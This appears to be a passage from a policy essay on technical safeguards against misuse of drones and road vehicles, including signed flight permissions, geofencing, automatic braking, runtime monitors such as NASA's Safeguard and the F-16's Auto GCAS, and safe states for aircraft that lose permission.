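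The second drone was much lighter, at about a quarter of a kilogram. On January 9, 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, this camera drone hit a firefighting plane on loan from Quebec. According to the US Justice Department, the operator had flown it about a mile and a half and lost sight of it. The collision left a roughly 3-by-6-inch hole in the wing. The crew landed unhurt, but the plane was out of service for several days when the city badly needed it.

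That drone weighed about a fifth as much as the lightest one in the helicopter simulations. Neither accident brought down an aircraft, and two cases are too few to estimate how often a collision would. But they show that an unarmed drone with no hostile operator can take a crewed aircraft out of use. A fleet under hostile control could try to do this repeatedly without anyone touching the drones after takeoff.

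### How many hands each case needed

The table sorts the cases by what somebody added to the vehicle, who added it, and what work people had to do on or in the vehicle.

| Case | What was added | Who added it | Work on or in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphrodite and Anvil, 1944 | Explosive | Owner | Alteration, loading and a crew of two for takeoff |
| Islamic State quadcopters, 2016–2017 | Explosive | Owner | Alteration, then loading before each attack |
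| Tu-141 in Zagreb, 2022 | Explosive | Unknown | Loading and launch |
| A-22 at Yelabuga, 2024 | Explosive | Owner | Alteration and loading |
| Armored personnel carrier, 2026 | Explosive | Owner | Alteration and loading |
| Nice, 2016, and New Orleans, 2025 | Nothing | Nobody | A driver |
| Berlin, 2016 | Nothing | Nobody (the attacker seized the truck) | A driver |
| RQ-7, 2011, and Los Angeles, 2025 | Nothing | Nobody | None after takeoff |

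In every case where the payload's origin is known, the vehicle's owner added it. The Berlin attack was the only one to use a seized vehicle, and the attacker added nothing to it. None of the attacks depended on harmful cargo other than explosives, and none was carried out by a military unit that had turned against its government. The cases show that converting unarmed vehicles is practical for a government or an organized armed group, but they provide little evidence about whether a rogue unit could do it in secret. The absence of a case involving a rogue unit is not very reassuring either, because few armies had large uncrewed fleets until recently.

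The labor of fitting payloads limits a plot, as some invented figures show. Suppose fitting one payload takes one person an hour, so arming 10,000 drones takes 10,000 hours. A thousand people could finish in ten hours, but one of them would probably reveal the plot. Ten trusted people would need 100 ten-hour days, with inspectors and colleagues around them. In a single night, those ten could arm 100 drones, which might be enough to commit a massacre but probably not to control a country. Guarding explosive stores and inspecting vehicles at random would make even the smaller plot harder.

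This protection depends on people loading the drones. An army that also automated its depots and ground crews would lose much of the protection, because the person who ordered the drones to fly could order other machines to load them first.

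## Permission checks on movement in civilian drones and road vehicles

A permission check on the warhead does little to stop a supply truck or a large jet from killing by ramming, so the natural next step is to require permission for movement too. Manufacturers and governments have tried this in civilian drones and road vehicles for over a decade. They mostly wanted to prevent accidents, trespassing or attacks by outsiders, and nobody designed these systems to restrain the owner of a whole fleet.

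| System | What it controls | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| India's No Permission, No Takeoff | Starting a drone's motors | A government website that issues signed permissions |
| MAVLink arm authorization | Starting a drone's motors | Any outside authority the drone's owner chooses |
| DJI's no-fly zones, until 2025 in the United States | Flight in mapped areas | DJI |
| Automatic emergency braking | Driving on after the system detects a collision risk | Sensors and software in the truck |
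| Swedish geofencing trials | Mainly speed in mapped areas | Cities and road authorities, through digital rules |

### India's signed flight permissions

India came closest to requiring a signed order for movement. In August 2018 its aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), published rules meant to stop a civilian drone from taking off without digital permission, a policy called No Permission, No Takeoff (NPNT). *Requirements for Operation of Civil Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* (2018) took effect that December. It required operators to get permission through a government website called Digital Sky before flying, and manufacturers to certify that their drones complied. International Airport Review argued for the scheme at the time, citing India's security environment as one reason for extra precautions.

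Drones weighing up to 250 grams needed no permission if they stayed below 50 feet in uncontrolled airspace or on enclosed premises. The exemption was sensible because few aircraft fly that low, although a drone of about that weight put a hole in a firefighting plane's wing over Los Angeles in 2025.

For most flights by drones over two kilograms, the operator also had to file a flight plan a day ahead and get clearance from air traffic control and the air force. But the drone verified only Digital Sky's signature, so anyone who controlled that signing key could have approved a flight that the air force had refused.

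The rules covered only civil drones and exempted the intelligence agencies' drones from registration and operator permits. Such exemptions are normal in aviation, but they mean the scheme provides almost no evidence about restraining a government's own fleet.

### What the Indian permission file contained

The permission was a small text file with a digital signature. *NPNT Test Tool* (2021), a Quality Council of India manual for the bodies that certify drones, includes a sample. The sample identifies the drone, its registration number and its operator, and has a field for the number of takeoffs allowed. It sets a maximum altitude of 200 feet and a period of eight hours. It also lists the corners of the permitted area, a plot near Mumbai of roughly 90 by 140 meters.

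Before a flight, the operator loaded the file onto the drone. Software on the drone checked the signature against Digital Sky's public key, then checked whether the file matched the drone's identity, registration number and operator, whether the current time fell within the permitted period, and whether the drone was inside the permitted area. The motors could be armed, meaning enabled to turn, only if every check passed.

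The certifiers tested each check separately. They loaded files with a bad signature, the wrong drone, registration number or operator, or the wrong time or place. The drone had to refuse each file and report the correct reason, then accept a valid one. These are good tests of a permission check because they cover refusal as well as permission.

The file also had fields for the weight and description of the payload, but the manual marks both as unused, so a drone carrying a bomb would have passed the same checks as one carrying a camera. DGCA relied on operators to obey rules against carrying explosives or dropping anything without special clearance.

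### What happened after takeoff

The flight tests show that the permission controlled little once the drone was in the air. After two ordinary flights, the tester had to fly the drone out of the permitted area and back, then on another flight keep it up past the end of the permitted period. To pass, the drone had to record each breach at least once a second. In the sample log, a drone spends about 15 seconds outside its area at a height of 59 meters and lands normally a minute and a half later.

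Certification under India's No Permission, No Takeoff (NPNT) rules tested whether a drone reported a boundary breach and did not require the drone to prevent one. A drone that stopped itself at the boundary would not have produced the breach record that the test required. India's aviation regulator, DGCA, separately required most drones to be able to return home or end a flight automatically. For flights in controlled airspace, it also required a geofencing capability, which uses a boundary drawn in software.

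The log was hard to falsify. The drone signed it with its own private key, and each log included a code derived from the previous one, so a missing flight would leave a gap in the chain. Such a log could help police find a careless hobbyist, but it is much less useful against a government that would be investigating itself. It also works too slowly to protect anyone, because the hobby quadcopter from the earlier impact-energy calculation could fly from the middle of the sample area to the boundary in three to six seconds.

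A gate on motor arming reduces a drone's ungated capacity to that of a parked aircraft until someone gives permission. After that, if nothing enforces the permission's limits, the drone has the same ungated capacity as one with no movement gate.

### Why India stopped requiring it

Few drones ever used the system. Aviation World's *Indian Drone Ecosystem* dates the first successful NPNT flight to July 2020, nearly two years after DGCA published the rules. By that December, India had issued registration numbers to only 41 drones, although every drone over 250 grams was supposed to have one. The outlet concluded that nearly all drones above that weight were flying outside the rules. The Ministry of Civil Aviation approved 34 sites for NPNT-compliant drones, but this did not bring unregistered operators into the system.

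In August 2021, India replaced drone rules that had taken effect in March with the Drone Rules, 2021, which simplified approvals and capped penalties at 100,000 rupees. According to the government's Press Information Bureau, NPNT ("no permission, no takeoff"), real-time tracking and geofencing were "to be notified in future", after which the industry would have six months to comply. National Law Review found that no safety features were mandatory when the Drone Rules came out, but it expected the government to require them soon.

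Mondaq's *The Drone Rules 2021* explains that operators would still need permission to fly in zones marked yellow or red on an official map. However, the drone itself no longer had to verify that permission before starting its motors.

The government's reasons were largely economic. *Cleared for take-off* (Alawadhi and Majumder, 2021) reports that top officials knew of the security concerns but thought restrictions would stifle a promising industry. The low take-up probably made the decision easier, because a permission check that most drones lack burdens the law-abiding operators who have it and does little to restrain the others.

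Engineering work on the onboard software has continued. ARAI's *Flight Module Compliance Levels* (May 2026), a certification document, describes two grades of flight module, the part of the drone that performed the NPNT checks. The grades differ in how the module confirms that nobody has changed the drone's certified software or hardware. At Level 0, ordinary software on the drone's main computer does this, while at Level 1 the check runs in a more secure, isolated part of the system.

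A Level 0 check can be trusted only if all the other software on the same machine can be trusted, which is the weakness Anderson found in the Honeywell computer in 1972. Level 1 is much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. Neither level by itself requires anyone to seek permission before a flight.

### Arm authorization in MAVLink and PX4

Open-source drone software offers a similar check as an option. Autopilot programs such as PX4 use MAVLink, a widely used set of messages through which drones communicate with ground stations and other computers. MAVLink's *Arm Authorization* describes a setting that stops a drone from arming its motors until an outside authority approves. MAVLink's developers wrote the check to comply with a NASA system for managing low-altitude drone traffic, and suggested that private companies might use the check too.

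When someone tries to arm the motors, the drone sends a request to the authorizer, which is usually a program on another computer. The authorizer can get information from the drone and from other sources, such as a weather service. It then replies with either an approval that is valid for a stated number of seconds or a refusal with a reason.

If approval arrives several minutes after the request, the propellers might start while someone is standing next to them, so the documentation recommends a different sequence of messages for slow authorizers. Threshold authorization would nearly always need that sequence.

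The approval is an ordinary message without an official's digital signature. MAVLink can optionally authenticate messages with a secret key shared by both ends, but this shows only that the sender holds the key, not that several particular people agreed.

The protocol also cannot show that anyone considered the request. In the PX4 forum discussion *Arm authorization*, a user describes testing the feature with a short program that approved every request. An approval left over from one attempt seemed to count toward the next, even after the program had stopped running. This was a bug and has since been fixed. It was minor in a test, but a check that accepts old approvals would be a serious problem in a system meant to let officials change their minds.

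The authorization has no further effect once the motors are running. It does not specify a route, area, altitude, speed or payload. Cutting the motors when it expired would make a quadcopter fall, so keeping the aircraft within limits requires a monitor that acts during flight.

The drone's owner decides whether to turn the setting on and which authorizer to use. This suits a delivery company that wants to keep its own pilots from flying in bad weather, but it gives no protection against the owner. The option is still part of the toolset, and MAVSDK, a programming library for MAVLink, includes components for building an authorizer. Developers can therefore use the feature, but its availability is weak evidence of how many drones use it or whether it has prevented any harmful flights.

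### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, built limits on movement into drones that people were already buying in large numbers. Its software compared the drone's position from satellite navigation with stored maps of restricted areas and prevented the drone from flying in those areas. Unlike the Indian permission, this check continued during the flight.

In 2015 DJI set out to add temporary restrictions to its drones' maps, such as those the FAA imposes around sports stadiums during events. A drone had crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament that year. Fortune (2015) reported that a mandatory update would cover several DJI product lines in the United States and Europe, starting in December. It also noted that such maps could be a problem for users, such as airlines, that might have a legitimate reason to fly drones in restricted places.

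On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its blocks on flying into no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. DJI (2025) announced that its two main flight apps would display official FAA data instead of its own maps, and that the no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who enters one now gets an alert and can dismiss it. The pilot still needs FAA authorization by law, but the drone no longer checks for it.

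DJI had made similar changes across much of Europe in 2024. It said that the changes gave control back to operators and fitted the aims of Remote ID, an American requirement for drones to broadcast their identity and position. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* also links the change to the principle that operators bear final responsibility. Remote ID can help the police find and punish a pilot after an illegal flight, but like the Indian flight log, it does not block the flight itself.

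According to Newsshooter, DJI said that its system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool". That is hard to reconcile with the zones where its drones would not fly. In 2018, DJI had also cited built-in altitude limits when it objected to the University of Dayton's video of a drone damaging an aircraft wing.

Critics feared more intrusions. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to deploy defenses against drones. The outlet disclosed that its investment affiliate held no related positions when the article appeared. Several reports linked the change to the January 9 collision involving a DJI drone over Los Angeles.

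That collision happened four days before the change, so the change did not cause it. It suggests instead that the old system had gaps, because the drone reached a firefighting plane while the blocks were still in force. One likely gap is a delay before a temporary restriction reaches the drone's map, but the published reports do not establish that this caused the collision.

It is still hard to judge how replacing the blocks with warnings has affected safety since January 2025. One test would be to compare the rate of unauthorized flights near airports before and after the update. The blocks probably stopped many people who did not know they were near an airport, and a warning should still reach most of them. The blocks would have done less to stop someone determined to fly there, since people sometimes find ways around limits on equipment they own. A rise in unauthorized flights could therefore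 come mainly from pilots who ignore the warning, but it could also reflect more drones in the air or better detection.

DJI's decision also showed that the company that wrote and distributed the geofencing rules could withdraw them from an entire fleet without any regulator's approval. DroneXL's *DJI Geofencing Shifts to FAA Data Integration* (2025) reports that owners received the change by connecting to the internet and accepting an update. Any movement gate has the same weakness if one office can change its software, no matter how many people have to approve each flight.

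### The truck that braked in Berlin

Automatic braking software applies the brakes without anyone's permission when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does not brake. A European Union rule adopted in 2012 required such systems in new heavy vehicles. Gizmodo quotes the rule's description of a system that detects a possible collision with a "preceding vehicle", so the rule was evidently meant for ordinary road accidents.

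Automatic braking became part of the debate about terrorism after the Berlin attack of December 2016, when German newspapers reported that the truck's automatic brakes had stopped it. DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016) gives the distance as 70 meters, while Global News, citing the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, gives about 80. People had at first thought that the truck's original driver stopped it, but authorities had since said that the driver was mortally wounded before the attack began.

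The account is plausible, but it rests on press reports of investigators' findings. It also shows how late such a system can act. Mott notes in *Autonomous Brakes May Have Saved Lives During Berlin Attack* that automatic brakes respond only after detecting a crash. The truck had already hit many people by the time it stopped.

The streets, crowds and vehicles in Nice were also different, so the much higher death toll there does not measure what the brakes achieved. But the truck in Nice kept going after each collision, and a system that stops a truck after its first few collisions directly addresses that problem.

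The automatic braking system responded to what was in front of the truck, regardless of who was driving, so it could act against a hijacker. An ordinary fleet-tracking system could report that a truck had been stolen, but security experts told Fortune (2016) that tracking could not be used to stop a hijacked one. Regulators had already adopted automatic braking to prevent ordinary crashes, so its cost did not have to be justified by its use against terrorists.

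### Sweden's geofenced streets

On April 7, 2017, a man drove a stolen truck through a crowd on Drottninggatan, a shopping street in Stockholm, and killed five people. That September, the Swedish government ordered its transport administration, Trafikverket, to arrange trials of geofencing in cities. The order, *Uppdrag att genomföra test- och demonstrationsprojekt med geostaket i urbana miljöer* (Regeringen, 2017), defines geofencing as technology that could ensure only permitted vehicles can be driven in a defined area, and gives the hijacking of heavy vehicles as one reason for the trials.

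The project's partners could change both the streets and the trucks. Trafikverket's *Övergripande handlingsplan*, a plan for moving from demonstrations to wider use, names Volvo Cars, the truck makers AB Volvo and Scania, and the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg. The press still presented the project mainly as a way to stop attacks. Davies (2018), in *Sweden's solution to vehicle rampage attacks*, described Sweden as rolling out technology that used satellite positioning to limit a vehicle's speed.

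The trials that followed were small, and their aims gradually changed. Stoldt (2022) lists demonstrations with six delivery vehicles, one concrete truck and one test vehicle. The concrete truck trial came closest to using a signed permission. The truck had a digitally issued exemption to drive where its load would otherwise have been a problem, while sensors measured vibrations in the road and buildings. *Smart Urban Traffic Zones* (2022), published by CLOSER, which coordinated much of the work, describes three zones in Stockholm and Gothenburg intended to make streets quieter, safer and healthier. One covered vans and trucks delivering groceries on Hornsgatan, a busy Stockholm street.

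By then, even news coverage had shifted its focus to the environment. The program began in response to a terrorist attack, but a 2022 Oman Observer article about it was headlined *Can controlling vehicles make streets more climate-friendly?*

The largest of these trials took place in 2024 in Enköping, a town northwest of Stockholm, with about a hundred vehicles, mostly city buses and trucks. In the town center, the system prevented the accelerator from taking a vehicle above a set speed. *Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024), from VTI, Sweden's transport research institute, reports that drivers broadly accepted the system and that the technology "more or less works well". The system had no noticeable effect on overall traffic, which is unsurprising because most vehicles in the town did not have it.

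This is fairly good evidence that a road authority can limit the speed of a cooperative fleet, but weak evidence about hijackers, because the drivers had agreed to take part and had no reason to resist. In another Swedish pilot, on bridges, one system limited trucks to 50 kilometers per hour and another only warned the driver, but drivers could override the limit. An override is reasonable in a delivery truck, whose driver may need to accelerate out of danger, but it would defeat the original purpose.

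The other obstacle was coverage, because vehicles of every make and age use public streets and an attacker can choose one without the system. The owner of a single fleet could install the system in every vehicle, which makes this problem much easier to solve, but the owner could also remove the system later.

If the limit held, it would help a great deal without stopping the vehicle. Trafikverket's plan gives example zones with limits of 40, 30 and 10 to 15 kilometers per hour. A truck traveling at 72 kilometers per hour covers 100 meters in five seconds. At 15 kilometers per hour it takes 24 seconds and has about one twenty-third of the kinetic energy. Most people on an open street could get out of its way, but it could still crush anyone who was trapped or unable to move quickly.

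## Tests of onboard monitors that can stop or redirect a vehicle

India's signed permission controlled little once the motors were running, unlike the Swedish speed limits, which applied throughout a journey. Engineers can keep an aircraft within limits after takeoff by adding a monitor, a small device or program that tracks where the vehicle is heading and can overrule its main controller. NASA and the US Air Force have tested such monitors on small drones and fighter jets. Most of the tests dealt with accidents, but in one series a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

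### How a monitor overrules a controller

Many monitors follow a design called the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as an unverified high-performance controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. In a drone, the main controller might be a neural network that picks the route. It proposes a command, such as a bank to the left, many times a second. The monitor calculates where the drone would go if it followed that command briefly and the backup then took over. If the backup could still keep the drone within its limits, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes control immediately, while it can still keep the drone within those limits.

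The monitor does not need to identify the cause of a dangerous command, because its prediction is the same whether the main controller proposed the command due to a software fault, a hijacker or a disloyal general. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which makes Anderson's 1972 requirement of a small, testable check much easier to meet. The monitor must still be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass.

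### A worked example of a geofence margin

A fixed-wing drone cannot brake to a halt before a boundary, so it has to turn away. Suppose one flies straight at a geofence at speed *v*. While the monitor detects the danger and the drone rolls into a turn, which together take a time *t*, the drone covers a distance *vt*. It then turns away in a level circle. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of such a turn as

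*R* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. After a quarter of the circle the drone is flying parallel to the fence, having moved a further distance *R* toward it. The monitor must therefore act at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*).

The table assumes a reaction time of two seconds and a bank of 45 degrees.

| Speed | Distance during reaction | Turning radius | Margin needed |
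|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 50 m | 64 m | 114 m |
| 50 m/s | 100 m | 255 m | 355 m |
| 139 m/s (500 km/h) | 278 m | 1,970 m | 2,250 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance but quadruples the turning radius. For a drone flying at 50 meters per second, a wind of 10 meters per second blowing toward the fence would add about 105 meters to the margin, and errors in the drone's measured position would add more.

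These distances limit how precisely a geofence can work. In a permitted area one kilometer square, a drone flying at 50 meters per second could safely head in any direction only from within a central square 290 meters on a side, about 8 percent of the area. Nearer the edge, it could still fly parallel to the fence. A geofence could therefore keep a fast aircraft out of a city but could hardly confine it to one street.

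### NASA's Safeguard

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia developed Safeguard, a geofencing unit for small drones. Young, Dill and colleagues explain in *SAFEGUARD* that commercial drones typically run their geofence on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so a single fault can disable both. Most also depend entirely on satellite navigation. Safeguard runs separately from the autopilot, and for tests its designers added a local network of ground transmitters as a second source of position data.

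Safeguard uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the outer one. Safeguard continually estimates how far the drone would travel if its flight ended now, and places a second boundary that far inside the first. A third boundary, further in, triggers a warning to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone away. The two inner boundaries move inward as the drone speeds up. If the drone still reaches the second boundary, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism, which might release a parachute or cut power to the motors.

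Young and colleagues used mathematical proof to check the software that detects a breach, and this exposed awkward boundary shapes that ordinary tests might have missed. They then flew an eight-rotor drone repeatedly across a boundary while Safeguard only recorded, and found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew at 8 meters per second toward a no-fly zone above a road junction, and Safeguard's warnings made it back away three times. When the researchers simulated an autopilot failure that made the drone ignore the warnings, Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone.

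NASA later tested a version of Safeguard that physically cut the drone's power. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totaling about four hours. Safeguard would end a flight if the drone came too close to a boundary, exceeded its altitude limit or lost either of its two GPS sources, or if the positions from those sources differed too much. In eight rehearsals, Safeguard's signal lit a lamp or cut a wire that was not connected to the drone's power. In two flights, a small explosive cutter cut the power to the motors.

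The first of those flights went wrong before the planned test began. The drone surged upward, then started an emergency landing without holding its position. An 8-knot wind carried it toward the boundary while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the permitted area. The second flight went as planned. According to NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*, the drone fell from nearly 100 feet into a safety net and was damaged but possibly repairable.

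The first termination is the better evidence because the monitor dealt with a real, unplanned failure. But two terminations of slow multirotor drones in light winds provide little evidence about larger or faster aircraft. Young and colleagues listed wind, vehicle dynamics and rugged hardware as areas needing more work.

Neither test addressed misuse by the owner. The operator loaded Safeguard's boundaries before each flight, and the power-cutting unit had a switch that disarmed it for testing. Both features are sensible in a research prototype, but an armed force that wanted to restrain its own commanders would have to take the boundary from a signed order and keep the vehicle parked whenever the monitor was missing or switched off.

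### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the longest record of saving lives of any onboard monitor. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

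In the fall of 1998, an American and Swedish team tested automatic ground collision avoidance in 29 flights with more than 350 test maneuvers, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides, according to *F-16 Reference*. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports that a later phase ended with its 103rd flight. That phase included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in just over 141 flight hours, according to Defense Update's *Air Force Research Lab Completes Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Tests*. The system entered service in 2014.

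Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. It also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal crashes of this kind. Confirming that estimate would require counting the crashes that happened anyway, as well as the saves.

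The individual cases are persuasive, though. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada training range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with saving their lives.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a monitor that pulls up needlessly could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on its avoiding these nuisance activations, which is why the system waits until the last moment to intervene. Their trust also depended on the system recovering the aircraft much as they would have. The published counts of saves do not include nuisance activations, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Nuisance activations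 would also be a problem for a movement gate, because soldiers would have a strong reason to disable one that kept interrupting legitimate missions.

Militaries evidently consider the system worth buying. NEWSru.co.il reports that Israel will install it under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Taiwan was testing new software for its F-16s after one crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two types of jet.

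A ground-collision monitor could also reduce ungated capacity. Crashing a Reaper into an occupied building is one of the attacks that a warhead gate does least to prevent, and a monitor that pulled the aircraft up from every predicted crash would counter it directly. The monitor's map would need to include buildings, and it would have to allow landings without letting an attacker disguise a crash as one. The F-16 version also has a pilot override, which suits a crewed fighter but would give a hostile operator an easy way to continue the dive. Such a monitor would not work on a loitering munition, which has to dive into its target.

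### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor called Guardrails against deliberately dangerous commands. In September 2024, they flew it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. A human pilot controlled the aircraft while Guardrails enforced limits on altitude, area and g-force.

Instead of switching abruptly to a backup, Guardrails blends the two sets of commands:

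command sent = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command.

The backup for the altitude and area limits was a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails continually predicts the smallest margin *h* that the aircraft would have left if it began that turn now. It then sets *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*), where *β* is a constant the designers choose. *λ* is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to one at the limit, where the backup takes over completely. For the g-force limits, Guardrails capped the command.

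In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In a geofence test, the pilot kept trying to roll toward the forbidden area for about 25 seconds, while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the fence. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break a combination of limits. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude and area limits throughout, though it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g. The team reports success on all 14 test points.

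This is the best evidence here that a monitor can withstand hostile commands, but even if the tests had been independent, 14 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19 percent. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and Guardrails sometimes intervened earlier than necessary. The monitor's mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

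The pilot could attack the monitor only through the controls. Nobody tried to alter its software, stored limits or position data. In one test, the pilot ended the experiment by taking over from Guardrails. The results are therefore encouraging for cases where a commander can send any flight order but cannot change the monitor, though they provide no evidence about cases where the commander's mechanics can remove it.

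*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) simulates a fixed-wing aircraft whose main controller pushes it toward a geofence. A backup controller steers the aircraft into a level circle far enough from the fence that it could keep circling until it ran out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A military version could reject a mission before departure if it would leave a drone without enough fuel or permitted time to return.

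NASA has also continued to test monitors in more realistic settings. Moore, Balachandran and colleagues describe more than 100 small-drone flights, some with encounters between vehicles, and three contingency maneuvers that gave safe responses. Ancel (2024) describes a system intended for flights over cities that runs independently of the autopilot and assesses risk in real time. It can start a contingency maneuver automatically or leave this to the pilot.

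### Flight termination at rocket ranges

A rocket launched from an American range normally carries a flight termination system, which can break the rocket up or stop its thrust. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground compares the rocket's track with limits drawn to protect populated areas. If the rocket is about to cross a limit, the officer sends one radio command to arm the system and another to fire it.

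Older receivers recognized commands by their combinations of audio tones. An outsider who learned the right combination and had a strong enough transmitter might have been able to destroy someone else's rocket. The newer Enhanced Flight Termination System encrypts its digital commands to hide their content and authenticates them so the receiver can reject commands from anyone without the right key.

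A destruct receiver authenticates commands to prevent an unauthorized person from stopping the vehicle, whereas an authorization gate prevents an unauthorized person from using it. If no valid message arrives, the gate keeps its function disabled, while the receiver normally lets the flight continue. Engineers can instead make the system end the flight when it loses the radio signal, but jamming or a broken radio could then destroy the vehicle.

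Some rockets no longer need an officer to send the command. SpaceX began using an autonomous system on its Falcon 9 in 2017. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position with rules loaded before launch and ends the flight if the rocket breaks them. The rocket may not break up immediately after the system fires its charges. SpaceX's much larger Starship took about 40 seconds to do so on its first full test flight, in April 2023.

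A destruct system on a drone fleet offers no protection if the commander who is misusing the fleet holds the only key. Giving the key to a court or another branch of government would help if the fleet's owner could not disconnect the receivers.

### Where an aircraft goes when it loses permission

A safe state is the condition a vehicle goes into when permission is missing or withdrawn. A parked vehicle stays parked. A truck on the road can usually slow down and stop, although stopping in a tunnel could be dangerous. An aircraft in flight has to come down eventually, and how it comes down can kill someone.

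In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a US Army presentation, Fornoff (2018) says that unmanned systems should be able to abort an operation and return to a safe state. After a critical failure, they should switch to a safe state configured in advance. These rules are sound, but the designer must still choose the safe state, which is the hardest choice because each of the main options for an aircraft has a serious drawback.

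| Safe state | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Circling or hovering | Fuel or battery power, and clear airspace | The aircraft stays near people and eventually runs out of energy |
| Returning to base | Navigation, a clear route and enough fuel | The aircraft may cross a city or other air traffic |
| Landing nearby | Suitable ground and working controls | The aircraft may hit someone or leave a live payload on the ground |
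| Ending the flight | A power cutter, parachute or destruct charge | The aircraft, its fuel and its payload fall on whatever is below |

Circling is the easiest choice to reverse. It gives the keyholders time to send a new order, and the army need not lose an aircraft because of a momentary radio failure. But if a drone has 40 minutes of fuel left and is 15 minutes from its base, it can circle for at most 25 minutes before it has to fly back. A circling drone also stays close to its potential targets, so anyone who regains control of it could quickly resume an attack.

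Returning to base is a natural next step, but it depends on software that may itself have failed. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault prevented it from returning automatically as intended, and it flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control. Fornoff lists unsafe returns to base as a typical concern with unmanned systems and advises operators to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission.

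A hostile commander who can choose the recovery point could also exploit the return route, because withdrawing permission would send the drones wherever the commander wanted. If they returned to the commander's own base, mechanics could refuel them and perhaps remove the monitors. The signed order would therefore need to specify the recovery points, including at least one outside the commander's control.

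Landing nearby ends the flight sooner, but it does not make a payload safe. A small multirotor drone needs little space to land, while a large fixed-wing aircraft needs a runway or a long stretch of open ground. Wind can also disrupt the landing. In NASA's first power-cut test, the drone was trying to land when the wind carried it toward the boundary.

Ending the flight is the most reliable way to keep an aircraft from going much further, but how far it still travels depends on the aircraft. Geuther and colleagues calculated that a multirotor drone at 30 meters, moving horizontally at about 5 meters per second, would travel 12.4 meters sideways as it fell. A 15-knot wind would raise this to about 21 meters. A fixed-wing aircraft might glide instead. One that moves forward ten meters for every meter it drops can travel three kilometers from a height of 300 meters after its engine stops, so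 it may need a parachute or another way to come down steeply.

The two NASA drones fell at up to about 17 meters per second. A five-kilogram drone at that speed has about 720 joules of kinetic energy, more than two and a half times the energy of the drone that fractured a skull in the cadaver tests. A parachute would reduce the force of the impact, but it would also let the wind carry the drone farther. It might also fail, as the main parachute did on the Tu-141 that crashed in Zagreb.

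Armed forces sometimes have to bring down a drone from outside. In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and used a crewed aircraft to bring it down before it could leave Afghan airspace. In December 2025, Turkey shot down an unidentified drone that had approached from the Black Sea. Yaylali (2025), in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*, reports that the ministry considered civilian air traffic when choosing how to do it. The drone apparently broke into small pieces that scattered over a wide area. It was small and barely visible on radar, which made it hard to track, so shooting down a large fleet of such drones would be a poor substitute for a monitor on each one.

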